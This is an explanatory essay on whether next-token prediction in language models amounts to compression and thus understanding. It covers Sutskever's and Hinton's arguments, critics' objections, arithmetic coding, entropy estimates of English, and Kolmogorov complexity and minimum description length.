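# Compression as a route from next-token prediction to understanding

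## What is the argument from prediction to understanding?

A language model is a program that gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on these models. Data compression means writing the same information in fewer bits, as a computer does when it makes a ZIP file. Prediction and compression are mathematically equivalent tasks. Several prominent AI researchers conclude from this that a program that predicts text well enough must have found the regularities behind the text, and so must understand what the text is about. The best-known advocates of this view are Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Geoffrey Hinton, in whose laboratory Sutskever worked as a student. Other researchers think the conclusion doesn't follow, though they reject different steps of the argument.

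### What a language model does

A language model receives text as tokens, usually words or parts of words, from a fixed list. After "To be or not to", for example, a model might give "be" the highest probability of coming next (Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026). To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text, and runs again on the longer text.

The probabilities come from a neural network, which consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds the products and passes on a result. A large model has billions of weights, and they store whatever the network has learned.

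Training sets the network's weights. An algorithm runs the network over real text, compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The loss measures how bad the predictions were. Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, give the usual formula, which amounts to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. In bits, this is 1 for a token given a one-in-two chance, 2 for one in four, and about 10 for one in a thousand. The loss is the average over all the tokens. A program that gave equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 15.6 bits.

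Companies then train the model further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The argument from prediction concerns the first stage, called pre-training.

Lossless compression lets one restore the original exactly, as with a ZIP file, while lossy compression preserves only an approximation, as with a JPEG photograph. A language model paired with a suitable coding program compresses text losslessly, because the code has to record only what the model failed to predict. The weights by themselves are at best a lossy record of the training text, which is what the writer Ted Chiang had in mind when he compared ChatGPT with a blurry image of the web. The mathematical link between prediction and compression is about lossless compression. The idea that a network compresses its training text into its weights is about lossy compression, which can discard the information one cares about.

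### The four steps

Sutskever and Hinton mostly make the argument in talks and interviews, where the pieces run together. Laid out in order, it goes:

1. Predicting text well is compressing it well.
2. Compressing text well requires finding regularities in it instead of storing it.
3. The regularities of text include regularities of the world that the text describes.
4. Whoever has captured those regularities understands that world.

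Steps 1 and 2 are claims about codes and files, and would also apply to the output of a slot machine. Step 3 is a claim about human writing. Step 4 depends heavily on what "understand" means, and much of the disagreement is about that.

### Sutskever's version

Sutskever traced the idea to OpenAI's beginnings in an interview with Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, the day after OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 (NVIDIA, *AI Opener*, 2023; transcript in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). The open problem in 2016 was unsupervised learning, meaning learning from unlabelled data. Sutskever bet on compression, because to compress data really well "you must extract all the hidden secrets which exist in it". An early result encouraged him. His colleague Alec Radford and others trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found a single unit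 that tracked a review's sentiment, though they had not trained the network to detect sentiment. This is a real, small-scale example of steps 2 and 3, although a reviewer's mood is a coarse fact that the words show fairly directly.

Sutskever's example in the conversation is a detective novel with a complicated plot and scattered clues. On the last page, the detective announces the culprit's name, and the task is to predict that word. Doing so reliably seems to require following who was where, who lied and who had a motive. Sutskever claims more generally that text is "a projection of the world", that a network which predicts text learns a representation of whatever process produced it, and that this representation becomes more detailed as the predictions improve. GPT-4 predicted the next word better than its predecessor, so on his view it understood more.

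The detective novel example shows what perfect prediction would take better than it shows what training produces. Suppose the novel has 100,000 tokens and eight equally plausible suspects. A model with no idea who did it needs 3 bits to encode the name. If its loss over the rest of the book is 2 bits per token, solving the murder shortens the whole code by about one part in 67,000, and slightly better guesses about punctuation could easily save as much. A model that had learned the habits of the genre could also favour the least suspected guest without following any clues. An advocate can reply that understanding motives and lies also helps predict thousands of other tokens, in this book and in every other story, and that total benefit seems to me the right measure of the pressure to learn them. How much that pressure shapes the weights is an empirical question, and the loss is a poor guide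 to the answer. Gomes and Shyam note that the loss falls predictably as models and data grow, while performance on tests of reasoning is much harder to infer from it.

Sutskever's colour example bears more directly on step 3. Networks that had read only text could still tell that red is closer to orange than to blue. He attributes this to visual information leaking into text, slowly but in enough volume for a network to learn from it. He estimates that a person hears perhaps a billion words in a lifetime, while a network can read trillions.

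Ilya Sutskever gave the argument its most quoted form in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Ilya Sutskever* (2023). He said that a program good at predicting the next token must understand "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He first denied that this is statistics, then granted that it is, but argued that compressing the statistics of what people write requires working out what about the world and people produces them. He also suggested that a good enough predictor could extrapolate to how an imaginary person with far greater insight would behave.

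Ilya Sutskever gave the most careful version of the argument in an August 2023 lecture at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, preserved in a machine transcript titled *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*. The argument compares compressing two files, X and Y, separately with joining them and compressing them together. X might be a large body of ordinary text and Y a task one cares about. A good compressor will use patterns in X to shorten Y, so the joint file comes out no larger than the two separate ones combined, and any difference in size measures the structure that X and Y share. This explains how practice on prediction could help with a task that nobody trained for. It also explains why prediction doesn't help when X is random noise, since the sizes are then the same.

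Sutskever turned to images for a direct test of the theory because, he conceded, the behaviour of the GPT models can be explained without compression, by saying that they learned how text on the internet tends to continue. In 2020 OpenAI had trained networks to predict the next pixel of a picture. The better they predicted pixels, the better a simple classifier could recognise objects from their internal values. The method reached 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, and came close to the best unsupervised methods of the time on the harder ImageNet collection.

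### Hinton's version

Hinton reaches the same conclusion through analogies. In Sana's podcast interview *Geoffrey Hinton*, he contrasts current models with old-fashioned autocomplete, which stored triples of words and looked up how often each third word followed a given pair. He argues that a program has to understand a question to predict the first word of its answer.

Hinton argues that large models manage this by finding common structure, because it is more efficient to encode many things through one shared structure. His example is the question of why a compost heap is like an atom bomb, which he says most people couldn't answer. GPT-4 can reply that the scales of energy and time differ enormously, but that a heap makes heat faster as it gets hotter, and a bomb makes neutrons faster as it makes more neutrons. Both are chain reactions, so a model that has encoded that idea once only needs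 to store the details about heat or neutrons for each case. Hinton believes that the network has compressed its knowledge into its weights in this way, and has done so for hundreds of analogies that people haven't noticed.

This argument depends on the network having limited capacity. A network with room for everything it had read could store facts about compost heaps and atom bombs separately and never relate them. Analogy becomes the way to lower the loss only if the network has too few connections, relative to the amount it reads, to store everything separately. Hinton's story is therefore an argument for step 2 that relies on a premise about capacity, and that premise needs to be checked. One good answer about compost can't confirm it, because the comparison may already have been in print.

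In the same interview, Hinton also cites an old experiment of his with handwritten digits. He trained a network on examples in which half of the labels were wrong, and kept each wrong label fixed so that the errors couldn't average out. The trained network still got its error down to 5% or less. If the wrong labels were spread evenly over the other nine digits, the right label was still by far the most common one for any given shape, so the correct labels formed a pattern and the errors were noise. The result shows that a network can extract the compressible part of its data, but not that it stores nothing else. According to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton AI and Our Future*, an undated online summary of one of his lectures, Hinton holds that language models store no strings of words at all. Taken literally, that is false, because models do memorise some training passages verbatim, as Millière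 and Buckner report.

### Sutskever in 2025

In November 2025, Sutskever gave Patel a second interview, also titled *Ilya Sutskever*. He still described pre-training data as the world that people project onto text, so he still accepted step 3. But his estimate of the result had changed. He said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data and knows far less, he said, but knows it more deeply and wouldn't make the models' mistakes. As an example, he described a model that introduces a second bug when asked to fix the first, then brings back the first when told about the second.

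He put part of the blame on reinforcement learning, which the argument from prediction does not cover. In this later stage of training, a model practises tasks for a score. He compared the result to a student who drills competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests without becoming a good programmer. He also said, based on posts on Twitter, that companies now use more computing power for this stage than for pre-training. If so, the abilities of current systems are less clear evidence for the argument than GPT-4's were, because nobody can credit them to prediction alone.

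### Three things people mean by "understanding"

Sutskever's 2023 and 2025 statements may contradict each other, or he may have used "understanding" to mean different things. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026), a philosophical paper on how understanding relates to compression, separates notions that the debate usually mixes.

"Understanding" can mean three things. The first is reliable competence on new cases, a fact about behaviour that one can test by changing the problem and seeing whether performance survives. The second is an inner model of the subject, some organisation inside the mind or the network that mirrors how the parts of the subject fit together. One can find it only by looking inside or by inferring it from the pattern of successes and errors. The third is the ability to explain, to set out principles that another person can check and learn from.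 Kepler's laws of planetary motion come close to providing all three, which may be why people rarely separate them. But a person or system can have some of these without the others. Queloz and Beckmann remark that some people who grasp a subject perfectly give incomprehensible lectures, and they expect a system trained only for predictive accuracy to end up with "opaque understanding", strong prediction from an inner model too complicated for anyone to follow.

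The four steps of the argument don't show that a language model can explain its answer. In the detective novel, the character in the drawing room gives the explanation, so the model only has to supply a name. Sutskever's 2023 statements are mainly about an inner model, a compressed representation of the world behind the text, while his 2025 complaint is about competence.

### Who rejects which step

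A common objection is that language models can't understand anything because they only predict the next token. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy, since it treats the goal that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does.

No one seriously disputes the mathematics of step 1, but Sutskever himself told the Simons audience that a fair count must include the size of the compressed parameters.

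Some sceptics reject step 2 and attribute the performance of language models to memorisation and shallow pattern matching. Millière and Buckner cite Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam among them.

Bender and Koller reject step 3 with a parable, retold by Gomes and Shyam, about an octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to predict two people's messages without understanding what the words refer to. Gomes and Shyam reply that centuries of writers have put knowledge of the world into text, so indirect contact with the world can be enough.

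Mitchell and Krakauer, whom Queloz and Beckmann quote, dispute step 4 for current systems because they take unpredictable errors and weak generalisation as signs that these systems lack understanding.

Queloz and Beckmann accept that an inner model which enables prediction is the core of understanding, but they deny that compression is the same as understanding. For example, a stenographer who rewrote the astronomer Tycho Brahe's planetary records in shorthand would compress them, as Kepler did, but would learn nothing new about the planets.

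## Why is predicting text the same problem as compressing it?

The first step of the argument, that predicting text well is compressing it well, has a short proof. A simple coding procedure can turn any language model into a compressor, and the better the model's probabilities, the smaller the files. The reverse claim, that any good compressor can serve as a good predictor, is more doubtful, and computer scientists worked out its limits only in October 2026.

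### What a token costs in bits

Suppose a weather station logs each day as sun, rain or snow, and we want to store the log in as few bits as possible. Each word needs a code made of 0s and 1s. The codes follow one another without gaps, so no code may be the beginning of another, or the reader couldn't tell where a word ends. A shorter code therefore leaves less room for the others. If 0 stands for sun, no other code can start with 0, so that code uses up half of all possible strings of bits. A two-bit code uses up a quarter, a three-bit code an eighth, and the shares can't add up to more than one.

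A code is shortest on average when each codeword's share of the code space, which is 2^(−length), equals the probability of the event it represents. If sun has a probability of 1/2, and rain and snow have 1/4 each, the codes 0, 10 and 11 match the probabilities exactly, and a weather log takes 1.5 bits per day on average. In general, an event of probability p should get a code of −log₂ p bits, which is also a model's loss on a token to which it gave probability p.

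The number of bits needed to encode a text is the sum of the bits needed for each token. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The probability of the whole text is the product, 1/64, and encoding it takes 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits. A weaker predictor that gives each token a probability of 1/8 needs 9 bits. The better predictor averages 2 bits per token and the weaker one 3, and these averages are their losses. Training a language model to lower its loss therefore trains it to compress text into shorter files, whether or not anyone uses it for that. This is why Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind call the standard training method a "maximum-compression objective" in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023).

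One can't compare the losses of different models directly, because models split text into different tokens. Training software also usually measures loss in nats, which use natural logarithms and equal about 1.44 bits each. In *Know Your Limits*, Badger and Neligeorge (2025) convert this loss to bits per byte by dividing it by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, and then by the average number of bytes per token. One of their small models had a loss of 2.6 nats per token on web text whose tokens averaged 3.92 bytes, which is about 0.96 bits per byte, compared with 8 for the uncompressed text.

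### Arithmetic coding

Giving each token its own code wastes most of the benefit of good prediction. A token with a probability of 0.9 should take about 0.15 bits, but its own code must be at least 1 bit long. Arithmetic coding, developed in the 1970s, avoids this waste by giving the entire text a single code.

To compress a three-day weather log that reads sun, rain, snow, an encoder splits a line from 0 to 64 among the three words in proportion to their predicted probabilities. It keeps only the stretch for the word that occurred. The predictor then computes new probabilities given the log so far, and the encoder splits the remaining stretch by those probabilities, repeating the process for each word.

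| Day | Stretch to split | Sun | Rain | Snow | Word in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 64 | 1/2: 0 to 32 | 1/4: 32 to 48 | 1/4: 48 to 64 | sun |
| 2 | 0 to 32 | 5/8: 0 to 20 | 1/4: 20 to 28 | 1/8: 28 to 32 | rain |
| 3 | 20 to 28 | 1/4: 20 to 22 | 5/8: 22 to 27 | 1/8: 27 to 28 | snow |

The final stretch runs from 27 to 28, which is 1/64 of the line. The compressed file only has to identify that stretch, and the number 27 does so. In six binary digits, 27 is 011011, so the log takes 6 bits. A predictor that gave each of the three words 1/8 would end with a stretch one eighth as long, and identifying it would take nine digits.

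Decompression repeats the same steps with the same predictor. The decoder receives 011011, which is 27. It runs the predictor on an empty log, splits the line by the resulting probabilities, and finds 27 in the stretch for sun. It adds sun to the log and runs the predictor again. Now 27 falls between 20 and 28, so the next word is rain. After rain, 27 falls in the last eighth of that stretch, so the third word is snow. The decoder also needs a signal to stop, which can be a special end token. The encoder and decoder need exactly the same probabilities. If one probability differed slightly, 27 could land in the wrong stretch, and the words after that would probably be wrong too.

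The fractions in this example fit binary digits exactly, which is rare. Delétang and colleagues encode the string AIXI with an invented predictor over three letters and get the interval from 0.322 to 0.341 on a line from 0 to 1. The ideal length is about 5.7 bits. No six-digit binary code covers a range that lies entirely inside the interval, so the code needs seven digits, 0101010, compared with 32 bits for the four letters in ordinary storage. Rounding adds at most 2 bits, because every interval contains the range of some binary code at least a quarter as long as the interval itself. Those 2 bits are added once for the whole text, so they hardly matter for a text of a thousand tokens.

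### What better prediction can save

How short the file can get depends on the source of the text as well as on the predictor. Entropy is the average code length that a predictor would reach if it had the source's true probabilities. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, proved in 1948 that no lossless code can do better on average. A real predictor's probabilities are somewhat wrong, and its divergence from the source is the average number of extra bits that this costs. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, derive the resulting bound for arithmetic coding:

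expected length ≤ entropy of the source + divergence of the predictor from the source + 2 bits

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. If a predictor gives heads a probability of 0.9, heads takes 0.15 bits to encode and tails takes 3.32, for an average of about 1.74. The divergence is therefore 0.74 bits per toss. A record of 1,000 tosses takes about 1,737 bits, plus at most 2 bits of overhead. A better predictor could save the 737 bits due to divergence, but not the 1,000 due to entropy. The sum of entropy and divergence is called the cross-entropy, and it is the loss that training lowers. Training can't change the entropy of the source, so it can only lower the loss by reducing the divergence.

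The bound holds on average for texts from that source. No lossless program can shorten every file, because there are more files of a given length than there are shorter files to turn them into. A program that shortens English must lengthen something else, so a compressor can only be good for particular kinds of data.

### How predictable English is

No language model's loss on English can be lower than the entropy of English. Shannon tried to measure this entropy in his 1951 paper *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*. Counting letters gives a crude answer. Twenty-six equally likely letters take 4.70 bits each. Using the real frequencies of single letters lowers this to 4.14 bits, and using tables of letter pairs and triples lowers it to 3.56 and about 3.3. Shannon had no tables for longer combinations, so he turned to people, who know a great deal about the statistics of their language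 without having counted anything.

Shannon had a subject guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, counting the space as a 27th letter and giving the right letter after each wrong guess. The subject got 89 of 129 letters right and mostly went wrong at the beginnings of words and syllables. Shannon then replaced each correctly guessed letter with a dash and noted that this "reduced text" holds the same information as the original. An identical twin who would make exactly the same guesses as the subject could restore the passage from it, since each dash confirms the twin's guess. The twin does the same job as the decoder of the weather log.

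In another version of the experiment, the subject kept guessing until the letter was right, and Shannon wrote down the number of guesses. In a passage of 102 letters, the first guess was right 79 times, and only eight letters took more than five guesses. This turned the passage into a list of numbers, most of them 1, which compresses well.

Shannon estimated the entropy of English from a hundred 15-letter samples of a biography of Thomas Jefferson, and from a similar test in which the subject knew 100 letters of text and guessed the next one correctly on the first try in 80 of 100 cases. The guess counts show how the subject ranked the letters but not how probable each one seemed, so they give only a range. The upper bound is the entropy of the guess numbers, treated as independent. For the lower bound, Shannon assumed the lowest-entropy arrangement that fits the counts, in which a few letters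 are equally likely and all the others are impossible. With 100 letters of context, the range was 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter. Shannon warned that the sampling error was considerable and that his proof of the lower bound assumed an ideal guesser, but he was otherwise fairly confident of both figures.

*A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English* (Cover and King, 1978) replaced the guesses with bets, because bounds from guessing don't generally converge to the true entropy, however long the test. The subject divides a sum of money among the 27 possible letters and gets back 27 times the amount bet on the right one. Betting a quarter of the money on the right letter, for example, multiplies it by 27/4. The subject's final fortune therefore determines the probability the subject gave to the whole text, and so its code length.

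Estimating the entropy of English this way no longer requires a human subject, because language models output their probabilities directly. *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, an online paper from around 1999, put the entropy below about 1.1 bits per character. No language model had reached that level at the time, but models since have. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) ran Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on 925 stories from Reddit and measured 2.56 nats per token, or between 0.9 and 1.2 bits per character at three to four characters per token. This is an upper bound on the entropy of the text, because it includes the model's divergence from the true distribution. They also found lower entropy in children's stories and higher entropy in poetry.

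Shannon suspected that longer contexts would bring the entropy down further. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, tested this with three public models and a small one they trained themselves. They ran the models on tens of thousands of long web documents and recorded the code length at each position. With 100 characters of context, the results lie within Shannon's bounds. The code length then keeps falling slowly out to about 10,000 characters with no sign of levelling off, although in poetry it seems to plateau. With more context, the models become almost certain of a larger share of the tokens. The small model learned short-range patterns early in training and long-range ones only gradually.

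This result bears on Sutskever's example of a detective novel, where the clues to the last word are scattered over the whole book. Text from several pages back does help models predict the next token. But long documents also repeat names, headings and stock phrases, and repetition alone would make later tokens easier to predict, so the result isn't evidence that the models follow a plot. A code length is a valid upper bound on the entropy only if the text wasn't in the model's training data, and public models may well have been trained on some of these web pages. Scheibner and colleagues concede that the differences between genres may reflect the models' training data. But they also counted characters in the raw text without using any model and found faint correlations across thousands of positions, so at least some of the long-range structure is in the language.

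The lowest figures come from much larger models. Badger and Neligeorge cite 0.54 bits per byte for Llama 3.1 405B and 0.55 for DeepSeek V3 on excerpts from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. Both are below Shannon's lower bound of 0.6, but they don't contradict it because his figure was for a reader with 100 letters of context and for a different kind of text.

### Making a compressor write

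Treating a compressed file of L bits as having probability 1/2^L turns a compressor into a predictor. To predict the next character, one compresses the text so far with each possible character added in turn and compares the lengths. The character that adds the fewest bits is the most probable, and each extra bit halves the probability. Repeatedly picking a character at random according to these probabilities and adding it to the text generates new text.

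Delétang and colleagues did this with gzip, a standard file-compression program that replaces repeated strings with short references and has no other information about English. They gave it 1,948 bytes of a Wikipedia article on the House of Lords and used it to generate another 100 bytes. One of the continuations includes "iswfommeeaa are nombban". Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, continued the same passage with "she may use either title, but the hereditary peerage is considered to be superior". The real article continues differently, but the sentence is fluent and on topic.

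gzip is a far weaker compressor of English than Chinchilla, so nobody should expect good prose from it. The conversion also loses much of what gzip can do. gzip saves bits on whole repeated strings, and testing one character at a time hides the saving. The word "Lords" may be cheap because it has occurred before, while its first letter alone costs about as much as any other letter. A gzip file also has a whole number of bytes, so many of the 256 possible next bytes must tie, and the choice among them is pure chance. Delétang and colleagues expect that looking several steps ahead would help, and they note that a good compression rate carries no strong guarantee of good samples.

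Mazor and colleagues point out that this method would have trouble even with a much better compressor. Code lengths are whole numbers of bits, so the ratio between the probabilities of two candidates is always a power of 2. If a source produces 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4, the method can estimate a half each, or two thirds and one third, but not the true values. The closer estimate, two thirds and one third, wastes about 0.014 bits per symbol, so the total waste grows in proportion to the length of the text.

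### Compressors that keep alphabetical order

The conversion in the October 2026 paper avoids this defect but requires the compressor to be what Mazor and colleagues call monotone, meaning that sorting texts alphabetically and sorting their codes always gives the same order. Arithmetic coding has this property because it lays out the stretches of the line in a fixed order. In the weather example the order is sun, rain, snow, so every log that starts with sun has a smaller code than every log that starts with rain. Other compression methods may not preserve order.

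For order-preserving compressors, the equivalence holds in both directions. A predictor whose loss is δ bits above the minimum yields an order-preserving compressor whose files average at most δ + 2 bits above the entropy. An order-preserving compressor that averages δ bits above the entropy yields a predictor whose loss is at most δ bits above the minimum. These figures are for whole texts, not single tokens. Both conversions are efficient, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the text's length.

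To turn a compressor into a predictor, we first decompress random bits, such as the results of repeated coin tosses. A text with a six-bit code comes out whenever the first six tosses match its code, which happens with probability 1/64. In general, a text with an L-bit code comes out with probability at least 1/2^L, so its negative log probability (base 2) is at most L bits.

A language model also has to give the probability of the next token, which requires the total probability of all texts that begin in a given way. There are far too many to add up one by one, but an order-preserving code makes that unnecessary. Texts that begin alike are neighbours in alphabetical order, so the random strings that decompress to them form one unbroken run, and a binary search quickly finds its two ends. In the weather example, the numbers for logs that begin with sun are 0 to 31, half of the 64, so sun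 has a probability of 1/2. The numbers for logs that begin with sun and then rain are 20 to 27, a quarter of those 32, so rain after sun has a probability of 1/4. The original predictor gave the same probabilities. The code introduces an error only once, for the text as a whole, while the method that Delétang and colleagues used on gzip adds one at every step.

Without the order, the binary search fails. Mazor and colleagues prove that no other efficient method can replace it in general if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a familiar candidate, because nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from their product on an ordinary computer. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but modern cryptography relies on them and most experts believe they do. If they exist, so do pseudorandom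 generators, which stretch a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient program can distinguish from coin tosses.

The proof builds a source from such a generator. Suppose the source picks a random seed of 1,000 bits, stretches it into 2,000 pseudorandom bits, and outputs those 2,000 bits followed by the seed. A compressor can keep only the seed, because the decoder can run the generator on it to recover the rest. This shrinks the 3,000 bits to 1,000, which is exactly the entropy, since the seed is the only random part. A next-bit predictor, however, has to predict the first 2,000 bits before it sees the seed. No efficient program can distinguish those bits from coin tosses, so the predictor can't do much better than 1 bit for each of them, and its total is at least about 2,000 bits, twice the compressor's. For long enough seeds, this holds for every efficient predictor,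 including one whose designer knows exactly how the source works.

The difficulty comes from the order in which the text is read. If the source printed the seed first, a predictor would need 1,000 bits for the seed and could then compute everything that follows. Shannon had noted that a language has the same entropy forwards and backwards, and his subject did only slightly worse backwards, guessing 66 letters right at the first attempt against 70 forwards. The artificial source also has the same entropy in both directions, but an efficient predictor needs about twice as many bits forwards as backwards.

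Mazor and colleagues also proved a near-converse. If one-way functions don't exist, even in a slightly weaker sense, then for any source that a computer can efficiently sample from, a good compressor yields a predictor that is almost as good, whether or not the compressor preserves order. Whether compression and prediction are equivalent in general therefore depends on an open question in cryptography.

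### How much of the slogan survives

The slogan "language modeling is compression" is true in that any language model can compress a text to within 2 bits of its total log loss on that text. The argument from prediction needs only this direction, because it begins with a program that predicts well. In the other direction, a small compressed file doesn't guarantee that the program behind it would also predict well. This problem rarely arises in practice, because many strong text compressors are predictors by design. PAQ8, for example, combines the predictions of many small models and passes the result to an arithmetic coder.

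Ordinary writing is also much easier to predict than a pseudorandom string. A detective novel resembles such a string in one way, since the author knows the culprit before writing the first page and the reader learns the name at the end. A compressor that stored the name first might encode the clues in fewer bits than an efficient program that processes the text in order. But novelists, unlike cryptographers, want readers to have a chance of solving the puzzle, so the difference is probably small.

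A more serious limitation is that the equivalence ignores the size of the predictor, even though the decoder needs a complete copy of it. The compression rates that Delétang and colleagues report for large language models become far worse once they count the weights. A program that contained the whole text and gave each correct token a probability of 1 would have zero loss on that text and compress it to at most 2 bits. The mathematics in this section would apply to that program just as it does to GPT-4.

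## When does a shorter description mean that a regularity has been found?

We have to count the length of the program along with the length of the compressed file, because otherwise the program could simply contain the text. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at this idea independently in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it.

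A million repetitions of "01" have very low complexity, since a one-line program prints them. The first million digits of pi look random, but a program of a few hundred characters computes them, so their complexity is low too. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. For example, there are 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits but fewer than 2^990 programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

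No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. With a few extra lines, it could go through all strings in order, stop at the first one with a complexity above a million bits, and print it. The extended program might be 11,000 bits long, yet it would print a string that no program under a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. The length of any program that outputs a string is an upper bound on the string's complexity, but there is no general way to prove that a shorter program doesn't exist.

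### Predicting with every program at once

Decompressing random coin tosses turns a compressor into a predictor, as the October 2026 proof about order-preserving compressors showed. Solomonoff's method, from 1964, does the same with a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, in place of the decompressor. If coin tosses supply the program, a particular program of L bits comes up with probability 1/2^L. The probability of a text x is the total for all the programs whose output begins with x:

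P(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

After a string x, the probability that the symbol a comes next is P(xa)/P(x). Suppose that only two programs fit the digits so far, one of 20 bits that continues with a 1 and one of 23 bits that continues with a 0. The shorter program has 8 times the weight of the longer one, so the next digit is a 1 with probability 8/9.

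If a 1,000-bit program prints the digits of pi without end, this predictor's sum always includes that program's weight of 1/2^1000. The predictor's total loss is therefore at most 1,000 bits, however many digits it predicts, so it must eventually become almost certain of each new digit. The same holds for any sequence that a program can produce.

No computer can run this predictor exactly, and every predictor that a computer can run misses some regularity. Hilary Putnam made the argument for this in 1963, and *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by running the predictor at each step and writing down a digit to which it gave a probability of at most 1/2. A short program can generate this sequence, because it only has to contain the predictor and this rule. Yet the predictor loses at least 1 bit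 on every digit. Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin put Solomonoff's scheme on a rigorous footing, with probabilities that a computer can approximate from below. But the predictions are ratios of these probabilities, and a computer can only approximate a ratio, without being able to determine how close the approximation is.

### Charging for the model

In 1978 the information theorist Jorma Rissanen proposed a substitute that people can use, the minimum description length principle, or MDL. Instead of all programs, one considers a limited class of models and picks the model M that minimises

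L(M) + L(D given M)

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to state the model and L(D given M) is the number needed to encode the data D with the model's help. A description of this kind is a two-part code.

A string of 1,000 binary digits, 900 of them 0s in no apparent order, takes 1,000 bits to write out. A model that gives 0 a probability of 0.9 encodes each 0 in 0.152 bits and each 1 in 3.32 bits, for a total of 469 bits. The receiver also needs to know the probability, which takes about 5 more bits.

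| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the digits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Zeros with probability 0.9 | 5 | 469 | 474 |
| Probability depends on the previous digit | 10 | about 468 | about 478 |
| List of all the digits | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Five bits are enough because the frequency needn't be exact. They can distinguish 32 values, and using the closest one to 0.9, which is 29/32, adds only 0.3 bits to the code for the digits. A thousand digits determine the underlying probability only to within about one percentage point anyway. In general, according to the formula in *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), each adjustable number in a model takes about half of log₂ N bits to state for N data points. The third model in the table has two such numbers, and the second would be worth stating only if it saved more than 5 bits.

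A model that lists all the digits leaves nothing more to encode, but the model is then as long as the data. Minimum description length (MDL) discourages this rote storage by adding the model's length to the length of the data encoded with it. The Hutter Prize for compressing Wikipedia also counts the decompressor's size.

A total of 474 bits is also strong evidence that the digits aren't coin tosses. At most 2^474 strings can have codes of 474 bits or fewer, out of 2^1000 strings of this length, so the chance that a fair coin would produce one of them is at most 1 in 2^526. This argument holds only if someone chose the code before seeing the digits, because one could always design a code afterwards that gives this particular string a single bit. Choosing among codes afterwards is allowed if the total includes the bits needed to name the chosen code. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum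 description length principle* works through the case of nine ready-made codes, where naming the best one takes log₂ 9 bits, or about 3.2.

### Charging for learning

The two-part code is awkward to apply to neural networks because MDL doesn't specify how to write down a model. As *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out, the same model can be short in one code and very long in another. Writing out every weight of a network at full precision can take billions of bits, even if training has barely changed the weights from their random starting values.

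A prequential code encodes each item with a model fitted only to the items before it. The receiver has already decoded those items and can fit the same model, so the model is never transmitted. For the 1,000 digits, a simple rule gives zero a probability of (zeros so far + 1)/(digits so far + 2). The first digit takes 1 bit because the rule starts at 1/2. If it is a zero, another zero takes 0.58 bits and a third takes 0.42. The total is 474 bits, the same as for the two-part code. Poor predictions at the start account for the excess over the best model in hindsight, here about 5 bits, which statisticians call the regret.

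The sender and receiver start with identical untrained copies of a neural network. The sender encodes a batch of data with the network, both sides train their copies on that batch, and they repeat this until the data runs out. The receiver ends up with the data and the trained network, although the sender never sent any weights. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the total message length as the area under the training-loss curve. Memorization gains little under this scheme, since memorizing a passage saves bits only if the passage comes up again.

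In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether regret predicts performance on new data. On CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, regret had correlations above 0.9 with the gap between a network's errors on training pictures and on new ones. They also proved that if a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper bound on a suitably defined description length of the trained weights. Language models don't meet this condition during ordinary pre-training, because the text so far doesn't determine the next word as fully as a photograph determines its label.

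A prequential code length gives only limited information about what a predictor has learned. For example, a million fair coin tosses take about a million bits to encode, whether or not the predictor has learned that the tosses are random.

### Regular and accidental parts

Kolmogorov proposed a way to separate the regular part of a string from the accidental part. A model of the string is a set of strings that includes it, and a full description consists of the model plus the bits needed to pick the string out of the set. For each possible model length, his structure function gives the smallest number of these additional bits.

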